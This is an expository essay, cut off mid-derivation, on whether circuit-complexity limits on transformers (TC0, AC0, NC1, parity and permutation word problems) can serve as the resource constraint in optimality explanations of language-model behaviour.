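# Transformer expressivity limits as resource constraints in optimality explanations

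## Explaining a network as the best solution within its limits

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Engineers choose an architecture, a body of text and a measure of error, but they don't write the rules the model uses to predict. A training procedure adjusts billions of numerical weights until the error is low. These weights are very hard to interpret, even for people who can inspect them, so researchers have also looked for ways to explain what a model does without deciphering its weights.

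An optimality explanation explains a behaviour as the best solution to a stated problem under stated constraints. Biologists explain the shape of a wing this way, and some cognitive scientists explain human errors of judgement similarly. For transformers, theorists can state the constraints unusually exactly using circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that sorts problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them. They have used it to prove that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute certain functions in one pass, whatever its weights. It is less clear whether these limits make optimality explanations precise enough to test.

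A machine that sorts mail shows how such an explanation works. The machine reads the handwritten postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or the line jams. Suppose it often confuses a hastily written 1 with a 7, although a slower program on the same computer would tell them apart. The time limit explains the mistake. The slower program takes longer than the gap between letters, and among the programs that finish in time, the installed one sorts the most letters correctly despite this error. Someone who didn't know about the time limit would call the mistake a defect. Giving this explanation doesn't require knowing how the program works internally. An engineer could refute it by finding a program that also finishes in time and makes fewer errors.

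### Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis

The mail sorter is a worked example from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), a classic artificial intelligence paper by Russell and Subramanian. They wanted to replace the ideal of perfect rationality, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. No real machine can do this, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches until it is certain will find the right move, but it will take perhaps 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for the best program instead of the best action.

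Let *M* be a machine, and let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of all programs that *M* can run. Let **E** be a set of environments, each with a probability *p(E)*, and let *U* be a utility function that scores whatever happens in an environment. The value of a program *l* is its average score:

$$V(l) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(l, E)$$

where *U(l, E)* is the utility of what happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*. Bounded optimality is the property of being the best program among those the machine can run:

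$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l)$$

Only programs for *M* are compared, so at least one of them meets the standard. A function can be computable, meaning that some program eventually returns its value, and still not be feasible on *M*, because no program returns the value when the environment requires it.

In an example from the same article, one decision procedure has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, another has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and a third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the optimal program is the best procedure that finishes in time, which is the 5-second one for a deadline of 6 seconds and the 7-second one for a deadline of 8. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3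 and is worth 0.21 on average, while the 5-second procedure is worth 0.25. The optimal behaviour changes with the environment, even though the machine and its procedures stay the same.

Psychologists have adapted the idea to people. Resource-rational analysis explains behaviour as the best use of limited computational resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a brain *B* as the one that maximises expected utility minus expected cost:

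$$h^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \right)$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that the brain can execute, and the cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. The method has five steps. The researcher states the problem that some part of cognition solves, assumes a class of algorithms and their costs, derives the best algorithm in that class, and compares its predictions with data. Finally, the researcher revises the problem or the assumed architecture where the predictions are wrong, then repeats the process or stops.

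Lieder and Griffiths offer this as a way to generate hypotheses. They do not claim that people are optimal, and some of the analyses they review find that people are not. In one line of experiments, people earned points for judging both quickly and accurately whether more dots were moving left or right. Theorists derived how much evidence a person should collect before answering to earn the most points per second, and people collected more. An optimality analysis can therefore fail, provided that researchers specify its parts before looking at the result.

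Both frameworks have an objective, an environment and a set of feasible programs. The objective and environment are needed to define "best". The set of feasible programs is needed because the optimum would otherwise be a perfectly rational agent, which no machine can implement.

### The problem that a language model solves

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the psychologist John Anderson's view that a goal, an environment and a set of computational limitations define the problem a cognitive system solves. For a language model, they match these with the training task, the training data and the architecture. The task and the data are matters of record. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) see an advantage here over the study of minds, because people write the training objective down explicitly and an analyst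 can reason from it to behaviour that is less well understood.

The objective is next-token log loss. If the model gives probability *q* to the token that actually comes next, it incurs a loss of −log *q*, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one. Write *p* for the true distribution of the next token after a given context. The expected loss then splits into two terms:

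$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy *H(p)* measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two agree. With no limit on computation, the best model outputs *p* itself.

This optimum is a Bayesian one whenever the text could have come from several sources and the context does not settle which. Call the possible sources θ. The loss-minimising prediction averages over them, with each source weighted by its probability given the text so far:

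$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{\theta} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:t})$$

Suppose a network is trained on records of coin tosses, where each record comes from a different coin and the coins' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After three heads in four tosses, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives heads a probability of 2/3. A network that reaches the minimum loss on such data makes the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner, however it computes them. Ku and colleagues recommend the Bayesian solution as a benchmark even for systems that only roughly approximate it, because a model's departures from it show which behaviour needs further explanation. In their example, the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite should have summed to one but systematically did not.

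The best-known predictions of this sort come from McCoy and colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for an input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). The second factor is how common the output is as text, regardless of the input. It should not matter when a task has one correct answer, because the first factor is then zero for every other output. But a network is unlikely to have estimated the first factor perfectly, so some wrong outputs will keep a little probability, and the second factor will favour the common ones. A model should therefore do better on a deterministic task when the correct answer is common text. It should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because training supplies more examples of the common ones.

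They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words with 97% accuracy if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. The models did much better at shifting letters by thirteen places, a common way to hide spoilers online, than by two places, which is no harder but about sixty times rarer in Internet text. As they had predicted, the probability of the input mattered less. When the models encoded text, it affected GPT-4's accuracy but had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's.

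Reasoning from the training problem succeeded here, and hardly anyone would have guessed the results by thinking of GPT-4 as a cipher-solving program. But the constraint contributes very little to the predictions. An ideal predictor would decode the cipher however odd the message, so every error in these experiments depends on some limitation, and the only one in the argument is that a neural network's estimates are imperfect. That is enough to predict the direction of an effect, but not its size or which deterministic tasks a network could master completely. McCoy and colleagues limit themselves to claims of the form "X is harder than Y" and expressly avoid saying that a model cannot do something.

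### Why the constraint is the weak point

An analyst has some room to adjust the objective or the data after the fact. McCoy and colleagues, for example, set aside instruction tuning, a second training phase that fits a model to human preferences, because next-word prediction took up far more of the training. That simplification has become harder to defend as developers have put more into the later phases. But this room is limited, because the loss functions and the data exist independently of anyone's explanation. An analyst can adjust the set of feasible programs much more easily.

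The bending is trivial in the extreme case, where the set contains only the program whose behaviour the analyst has just observed. That program maximises *V*, however badly it performs. More realistic cases are harder to spot. Suppose a model multiplies two-digit numbers well and six-digit numbers badly, and an analyst attributes this to a small working memory. If the model then sorts long lists without trouble, the analyst can reply that the shortage affects only carried digits, so the model is still doing the best it can. Each explanation fits the data available at the time, but no result could have counted against the claim of optimality.

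Critics raised this problem in the commentaries printed with Lieder and Griffiths' article. Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Researchers invoke time limits to explain decisions, storage limits to explain memory and the effort of communicating to explain language, and Bates and his co-authors feared that this would produce a collection of just-so stories. They proposed to admit only limits on the capacity of an information channel, measured as the mutual information between its input and output. Lieder and Griffiths replied that they already require empirical grounds or an empirical test for any constraint, and that channel capacity does not capture limits on how much computation a system can perform on a representation. They granted that identifying the limits is a bottleneck. Poor performance can come from a tight constraint,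 a bad strategy or both, and researchers often cannot separate these from behaviour alone. They can identify the constraint by assuming that the strategy is optimal, but they then cannot use the same data to test that assumption.

This looseness may be tolerable in the study of people, and it is partly deliberate. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) had already asked which constraints a modeller should assume and when, and answered that many different abstractions of the true cognitive architecture can be informative. Nobody has a specification of the brain from which to derive the right abstraction, but engineers do have the specification of a transformer.

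Game theory shows how much a constraint can explain when it comes from a formal definition of the machine. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When unbounded players repeat the game for a known number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. This result is proved from the memory bound, which was not tuned to fit observed play.

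An expressivity class could do the same for transformers. It is the set of functions an architecture can compute, each with some setting of its weights. A theorist derives it from the architecture's definition, before anyone trains or tests a model.

### What happens in a forward pass

A forward pass runs the input through all the network's layers once and yields one output token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard formal version. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then go through *L* layers, each with two stages.

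The first stage is attention, which moves information between positions. For each position *i* the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices, and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys determine how much position *i* takes from position *j*:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_{i,m})}$$

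where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights α are positive and sum to one, and position *i* receives the average of all the values under these weights. In a model that generates text, each position takes only from itself and earlier positions. This is soft attention, the kind in practical use. Theorists also study hard attention, which reads only the top-scoring position or positions. A layer usually runs several attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds their output to the vectors it started with.

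In the second stage, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer predicts the next token from the final position's vector.

Three quantities describe the resources of such a network. Its depth is the number of layers *L*. Its precision is the number of bits *p* used to store each number. Its width, as Kolaitis and Sengupta define it, is the product *Hdp* of the number of heads *H*, the length of the vectors *d* and the precision *p*. Precision matters to the theory because a head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* positions gives each a weight of 1/*n*, and if the number of bits stays fixed while the text grows, that weight eventually rounds to zero. Most theorists therefore assume log precision, a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of *n*. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about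 17.

All positions in a layer can compute at the same time, so only the layers have to run one after another, and their number does not depend on the input. A ten-token question and a 100,000-token document pass through the same *L* layers. The document gets more total computation but no more consecutive steps. This limit corresponds to a fixed deadline in the mail sorter example.

### Circuits and the classes AC0, TC0 and NC1

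Circuit complexity describes this kind of broad but shallow computation. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps the circuit needs when all gates work in parallel. A gate's fan-in is the number of bits it receives.

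A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length *n* and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. In the three classes that matter most here, size can grow at most polynomially in *n*.

AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. One such problem is deciding whether a string of bits contains two 1s in a row. Each neighbouring pair has its own AND gate, and a single OR gate combines the results. A longer string needs more gates, but the depth stays at two.

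TC0 adds majority gates to AC0. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so one gate solves the majority problem, which is to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s. AC0 circuits, which have constant depth and polynomial size and use only AND, OR and NOT gates, cannot solve it.

NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of *n* but restricts gates to two inputs. One problem in NC1 is deciding whether five cups in a row end up in their original order after a list of *n* instructions, each of which rearranges them. A circuit can merge the instructions two at a time into single rearrangements, then merge the results in the same way until one rearrangement is left. Each merger takes a fixed number of gates, and a list of 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds. NC1 contains all of TC0, because a circuit of logarithmic depth can count the 1s in its input and so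 replace a majority gate.

Mathematicians have not shown that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, although most expect it. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open even whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. PTIME contains NC1, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have settled that question too. Such statements now need a date, since Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post from late November, that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. OpenAI had also proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices, a result that Aaronson had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

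A theorem shows that a transformer with soft attention and log precision can solve only problems in TC0 in a forward pass, because a constant-depth circuit can reproduce each of its layers. Theorists cannot adjust this bound to fit a benchmark result, but they have some choice in how they model the network. With a fixed number of bits, the same architecture can solve only problems in AC0, and with unlimited precision it may gain power that no physical machine has. The classes also describe how circuits grow over all input lengths, whereas a real model has a maximum input length. Choosing among a few published assumptions still leaves far less freedom than inventing a new limitation for each failure.

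If we replace $\mathcal{L}_M$ with such a class, the optimum becomes the function in that class with the lowest expected log loss. What can we then predict about a trained transformer from an optimality explanation that we couldn't predict from the loss and the data alone?

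## Why one forward pass is a constant-depth circuit

Any such prediction is only as reliable as the claim that a transformer cannot compute anything outside its class. For TC0, this claim has been proved. For every log-precision transformer that answers a yes-or-no question about a text of *n* tokens, some family of TC0 circuits gives the same answers. The theorem extends to next-token prediction because a circuit can compute each bit of the chosen token's number as a yes-or-no answer.

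The proof works by translating the forward pass into a circuit. As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, theorists build a small circuit for each operation in a layer, wire these circuits together, and then connect the layers end to end.

### Translating a layer into gates

The simplest version of the translation assumes *p*-bit fixed-point numbers, with *p* proportional to log *n*, and vectors whose length *d* does not grow with the text. Under these assumptions, two building blocks are enough for the translation.

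One is a lookup table. A table with 2<sup>m</sup> rows lists every value of a function of *m* bits. In the circuit, each row gets an AND gate that outputs 1 only when the input matches that row, and each output bit gets an OR gate that collects the rows where the bit is 1. Counting the NOT gates, this takes three levels of gates, however complicated the function is. The price is size, since every extra input bit doubles the table. Log precision keeps the size under control, because a function of $c \log_2 n$ bits needs only

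$$2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$$

rows, which is polynomial in *n*. For a text of 100,000 tokens and 17-bit numbers, the table for multiplying two numbers has 2<sup>34</sup> rows, or about 17 billion. Nobody would build it, but the definition of TC0 allows it.

The other building block adds up *n* numbers, one from each position. Together they have far too many bits for a lookup table, so the circuit uses majority gates. Fixing some of a majority gate's inputs at 0 or 1 turns it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least *k* of its remaining inputs are 1. Suppose the circuit has to add 3, 1 and 2, which are 11, 01 and 10 in binary. It sends each units bit along one wire and each twos bit along two wires to a row of threshold gates, one for each *k* from 1 to 9. Six wires carry a 1, so the gates for 1 to 6 output 1 and the others output 0. Three more levels of gates find where the 1s stop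 and write the total in binary. For longer numbers, a bit worth 2<sup>c</sup> needs 2<sup>c</sup> wires, and the circuit needs a gate for every possible total up to about *n* × 2<sup>p</sup>. Both numbers are polynomial in *n* if *p* is proportional to log *n*.

With these parts, a whole layer becomes five stages:

1. **Scores.** For each pair of positions *i* and *j*, a lookup table takes the two vectors and outputs the exponential of the attention score. The table covers the query and key matrices, the product of query and key, the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ and the exponential. The circuit contains *n*<sup>2</sup> copies of it, side by side.
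2. **The softmax denominator.** For each position *i*, an adding circuit sums these exponentials over all *j*.
3. **Weights.** For each pair, a table divides the exponential by the sum, which gives the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, and multiplies the value vector of position *j* by it.
4. **The weighted average.** For each position *i*, adding circuits sum the weighted values over all *j*, with one circuit for each coordinate of the vector.
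5. **The feed-forward block.** For each position, a last table takes the results of all the heads and the position's previous vector, and outputs its new vector. This block uses only the *d* numbers at one position, so the table can also include any rescaling of the vector that the architecture applies.

The three tables take three levels each and the two sums take four each, so one layer of the network takes 17 levels. A network with 100 layers becomes a circuit about 1,700 levels deep. A longer text makes the circuit wider, mostly because of the *n*<sup>2</sup> pairs, but not deeper. The argument would fail if engineers added a layer every time the text doubled in length, since the depth would then grow with log *n*. For a text-generating model, the circuit leaves out the pairs in which *j* comes after *i*.

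Only the two sums use majority gates. Everything else in a transformer layer is a calculation on one or two positions at a time, which AND, OR and NOT gates can handle. A transformer can count across the whole text because soft attention takes averages.

### More bits and exact arithmetic

The tables and the repeated wires both become too large if the precision grows much faster than log *n*. But Chiang (2024) proves in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits grows polynomially with the length of the text, which largely rules out rounding as the source of the limit.

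Chiang replaces the tables with circuits for arithmetic. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and divide integers with polynomially many bits, and can even multiply *n* such integers together. For the exponential, the circuit adds up the first terms of the series

$$e^r = 1 + r + \frac{r^2}{2!} + \frac{r^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

where the number of terms needed is proportional to the number of bits. Sums of floating-point numbers are harder, because one number may be astronomically larger than another. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar size, with wide gaps between blocks. He adds the numbers within each block exactly. The block with the largest sum fixes the total almost completely, and the next one matters only when the total lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, where its sign decides the direction of rounding.

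He also considers a softmax transformer that computes with exact real numbers. It is also in TC0 if its final output is always at least 2<sup>−q(n)</sup> away from the boundary between yes and no, for some polynomial *q*. Only a network whose answers depend on smaller differences could be outside TC0, and no physical computer could read those differences.

### How the bound changes with the idealisation

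Published bounds on what transformers can express may look contradictory because they assume different versions of the transformer. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists these assumptions. The kind of attention and the numerical precision make the most difference.

Under unique hard attention, each head copies the value from a single top-scoring position. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that such transformers solve only problems in AC0, even with unlimited precision. Each layer brings in one more position per head, so after a fixed number of layers a vector depends on the tokens at a fixed number of positions. A circuit can record these tokens and positions in O(log *n*) bits, and it can find the top score using only comparisons, without adding up *n* numbers.

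Average-hard attention splits its weight equally among all the positions that tie for the top score. Averaging requires sums again, and therefore majority gates. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith placed this version in TC0 in 2022, assuming log precision. Chiang later proved the same result without rounding, for networks with rational weights and no layer normalisation, the usual rescaling step. He stores each number as an exact fraction, and adding *n* fractions over a common denominator can multiply the number of bits by *n*. After *L* layers, the numbers can have on the order of *n*<sup>L</sup> times as many bits as at the start, which is polynomial in *n* only because *L* is fixed.

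Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that softmax transformers with log precision are in uniform TC0. Uniformity means that one simple procedure describes the circuits for all input lengths, which rules out building answers into a separate circuit for each length. They and Chiang use a strict form of uniformity, in which a program can answer any question about the gates of the *n*th circuit in time proportional to log *n*. A transformer fits this requirement because it uses the same weights at every length.

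| Attention | Precision | Upper bound | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Unlimited | AC0 | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Average-hard | Logarithmic | TC0 | Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith |
| Average-hard | Exact fractions | Uniform TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | Logarithmic | Uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | Polynomial | Uniform TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | Constant | AC0 | Several groups, listed by Kolaitis and Sengupta |

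Kolaitis and Sengupta credit the constant-precision bound to Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, to Li and colleagues, and to Merrill and colleagues. The bound depends on how rounding is done. Li and colleagues round after every addition, so a running count of 1s stops growing once it reaches the largest value the format can handle. AND, OR and NOT gates can also count up to a fixed limit. Other theorists add exactly and round once at the end, and Chiang notes that such choices can change what a transformer can express.

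At the input lengths people use, log precision describes actual models better than the fixed precision behind the AC0 bound, even though real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. The standard 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to about 16 million, which is more tokens than most models accept.

These are upper bounds, and a given architecture may compute fewer functions. Li and colleagues showed that log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if vector length may grow polynomially with text length, but engineers keep vector length fixed. Barceló and colleagues found problems in AC0 that no transformer with unique hard attention can solve. An analyst who treats TC0 itself as the set of feasible programs will therefore sometimes include programs that the transformer cannot implement.

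### Multiplying permutations

The standard example of a problem beyond the bound is a word problem, the task of computing the product of a sequence of group elements. S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, and A5 is the subgroup of the 60 that take an even number of swaps.

Take five cups in the order ABCDE and two instructions from A5. Instruction *r* moves the first cup to the end of the row. Instruction *t* moves the first cup to third place, so that the second and third cups each shift forward by one. The product *r*, *t*, *r* then goes as follows:

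| Step | Instruction | Order of the cups |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABCDE |
| 1 | *r* | BCDEA |
| 2 | *t* | CDBEA |
| 3 | *r* | DBEAC |

The same instructions in the order *r*, *r*, *t* give DECAB. If *r* were the only instruction, a circuit could count how often it occurs and take the remainder after dividing by five. With both instructions, counting is not enough, because the effect of *t* on a cup depends on where the earlier instructions have put that cup. The obvious method applies the instructions one at a time, so 1,000 instructions take 1,000 steps.

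Merging the steps in pairs is faster, and it puts this problem in NC1. Here, steps 2 and 3 combine into one rearrangement that turns any row ABCDE into CADEB, and applying it to BCDEA gives DBEAC again. But the number of rounds still grows with log *n*, and no one knows how to compute the product in constant depth.

However, the fact that a problem looks serial is poor evidence that it is hard. With three cups, the order of the instructions still matters, but a TC0 circuit can compute their product. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation, possibly followed by a swap of two fixed places, and each swap reverses the direction of the rotations after it. The circuit counts the swaps before each instruction, gives each rotation a plus or minus sign depending on whether that count is even or odd, and adds up the rotations. This takes two rounds of counting, and four cups take a few more.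 The method fails at five cups because A5 does not split into smaller groups in this way.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problems of A5 and S5 are complete for NC1. They belong to NC1, and a simple translation turns every other problem in NC1 into one of them. In his construction, the identity permutation stands for 0 and a permutation that moves all five objects in a cycle stands for 1. To compute the AND of two bits with permutations *a* and *b*, he multiplies

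$$a \cdot b \cdot a^{-1} \cdot b^{-1}$$

If either *a* or *b* is the identity, the product cancels to the identity, which represents 0. If they are suitably chosen five-cycles, the product is another five-cycle, which represents 1. Each level of AND gates makes the list of permutations four times as long, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a list of at most $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ permutations, which is polynomial in $n$. A constant-depth threshold circuit for A5 would then solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1.

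Barrington and his co-authors later extended this to all regular languages, the problems that a machine with fixed memory can solve in one reading of the input. Each is either complete for NC1 or solvable by AC0 circuits with extra gates that count modulo a fixed number. Chiang combines this with other results to give a nearly complete account of which regular languages transformers with average-hard attention can recognise. With suitable position encodings, they can recognise every regular language solvable by AC0 circuits with these extra gates, but they can recognise the NC1-complete ones only if TC0 equals NC1.

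Chiang also gives an example closer to ordinary text: logical formulas without variables, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check in one pass that the brackets match, but deciding whether such a formula is true is NC1-complete.

This limit applies to a single network that has to work at every length. A network with enough layers for ten rounds of merging could multiply any list of up to 1,000 permutations. The theory therefore predicts that a fixed network fails beyond some length, but not what that length is. Experimenters have used word problems to look for such failures.

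### The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ

Log-precision transformers of fixed depth are provably in TC0, and the A5 word problem is provably complete for NC1. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no such transformer can multiply arbitrarily long lists of permutations from A5 in one pass. That the two classes differ is a conjecture. If they were equal, transformers would still be in TC0, but the bound would no longer exclude this task.

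The limits from AC0 need no such assumption. Since the majority problem is outside AC0, a transformer with unique hard attention cannot determine whether most of the symbols in a long enough binary text are 1s. Theorists have proved exponential lower bounds for AC0 and are still improving them, as in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026).

Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are much weaker. An entry in an online list of open problems, *TC0 wires*, recorded the separation of TC0 from NC1 as open on 10 August 2026. The best general bound it gives, from Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks in 1997, is that a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs about

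$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}, \qquad c \approx 2.41$$

wires to decide whether the number of 1s in its input is odd. For a million inputs and a depth of five, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1.2 million wires, barely more than one per input. Yet the gap may be narrower than it looks. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of this form for an NC1-complete problem would separate the classes, provided it held for every *c* above 1. A well-known barrier stands in the way. The usual kind of lower-bound proof also yields a test that tells pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, and TC0 appears to contain pseudorandom functions that pass every efficient test.

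AI systems have since settled many questions in complexity theory, but apparently not whether TC0 equals NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none separates the two classes. In November OpenAI proved that the difficulty of testing whether a list contains a repeated entry has a lower bound that grows faster than the length of the list. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) formally connects this bound to ordinary Boolean circuits. The bound can't separate TC0 from NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can solve the problem by comparing all pairs of entries at once.

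The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not help directly either. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, may be much weaker than Boolean ones. He sees no technique in the proof for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson wrote in late November that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, but Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published on 3 December, expects none in his lifetime. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

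The most publicised refutation of the autumn concerned running times. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, takes time at least 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI disproved this in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial factor times

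$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

Transformers are still contained in TC0, because the proof constructs a circuit and doesn't depend on how hard 3-SAT is. The algorithm also doesn't show that TC0 equals NC1. An ordinary computer can already multiply *n* permutations in *n* quick steps, and the open question is whether a constant-depth circuit can multiply them too.

The refutation does weaken one argument for the conjecture, that most experts believe it. Many theorists had also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis before an unexpected algorithm refuted it. A constant-depth circuit for A5 would be a similar discovery.

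## Parity and the gap between expressible and learned

Parity is the best-known task whose limit has been proved without relying on a conjecture. A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, so 10110, with three 1s, is odd. Anyone reading from left to right can compute parity by remembering whether the count so far is odd. Stacked negations pose the same problem, since the truth of "not not not true" depends on whether the number of nots is odd. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. TC0 circuits can, because they can add up the bits and read the last binary digit of the total.

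Researchers have repeatedly failed to train transformers to compute parity on long strings. The theorem about AC0 doesn't explain these failures, because it applies to hard attention and real models use soft attention.

### Hahn's proof for hard attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that no transformer with hard attention computes parity for inputs of every length. The proof fixes a few input bits so that the attention heads attend to those bits and to almost none of the others.

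In a network with one layer and one head that answers from the last position, fixing the last bit also fixes the query. Every other position then has two possible scores, one for a 0 and one for a 1. We can find the position that can reach the highest score and give it the bit that achieves that score. The head then reads the same position whatever the remaining *n* − 2 bits are, so the answer cannot depend on them, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

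In a deeper network, the proof has to capture a head at every position while fixing only a small share of the bits. Hahn fixes bits at random and shows that some choice works for all the heads. Each vector in the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, and the same argument removes the next layer. Hahn proves that for any share *C* below 1, at least *Cn* bits can stay free while the output depends on at most *c* of them, where *c* does not grow with *n*.

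This holds for any numerical precision, any size of weights and any feed-forward block. However, *c* grows explosively with depth. Each layer replaces it with

$$c\,(2^{c} k H + 1)$$

where *H* is the number of heads and *k* is a constant from the proof. Even with *k* = *H* = 1, the values run 1, 3, 27 and then 3.6 billion, so for a three-layer network this proof guarantees failure only on strings of billions of bits.

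The proof also does not apply to every task that depends on the whole string. A hard-attention head can check whether a string is all 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one, because a single 0 shows that it isn't. Parity can't be determined until every bit is known.

### Soft attention and confidence

Soft attention gives every token some weight, so Hahn uses a different argument for it. If all attention scores lie between −*A* and *A*, no attention weight in a text of *n* tokens can exceed $e^{2A}/n$. Changing one symbol may greatly alter the vector at its own position, but it alters the vectors at other positions only by an amount of order 1/*n*. The feed-forward blocks and later layers magnify this by at most a constant factor. Therefore, unless the changed symbol is the last one, the vector that determines the answer moves by at most *K*/*n*, where *K* depends on the network's weights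 but not on *n*.

Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities. A network that computes parity must put its outputs for them on opposite sides of a threshold, but these outputs are only *K*/*n* apart, so both lie close to the threshold. If the strings are long, the network might give "odd" a probability of 0.501 for one and 0.499 for the other. It would still classify both correctly by choosing the likelier option, but its log loss would be 0.997 bits per string, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

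Hahn's theorem for soft attention shows that the loss approaches chance level as the text grows, but it does not rule out perfect accuracy. It also assumes that the weights stay fixed as the text gets longer. If the maximum length is known in advance, larger output weights can turn a small difference into a confident answer.

### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, settled whether soft attention can compute parity by writing down the weights of a two-layer network that does. A marker token at position 0 collects the answer. Let *n* be the number of tokens including the marker, and *k* the number of 1s. The network works in three steps:

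1. **Count the 1s.** A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions. It obtains the average *k*/*n*, and also 1/*n*, the marker's share.
2. **Mark position *k*.** The position encoding gives each position *i* the number *i*/*n*. The feed-forward block combines it with the two averages to compute

$$\frac{\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)}{n}$$

which is 1/*n* at position *k* and 0 everywhere else.

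3. **Check whether that position is odd.** In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones. The difference between what they read at the marked position is positive if *k* is odd and negative if it is even.

When *n* is even, the difference is

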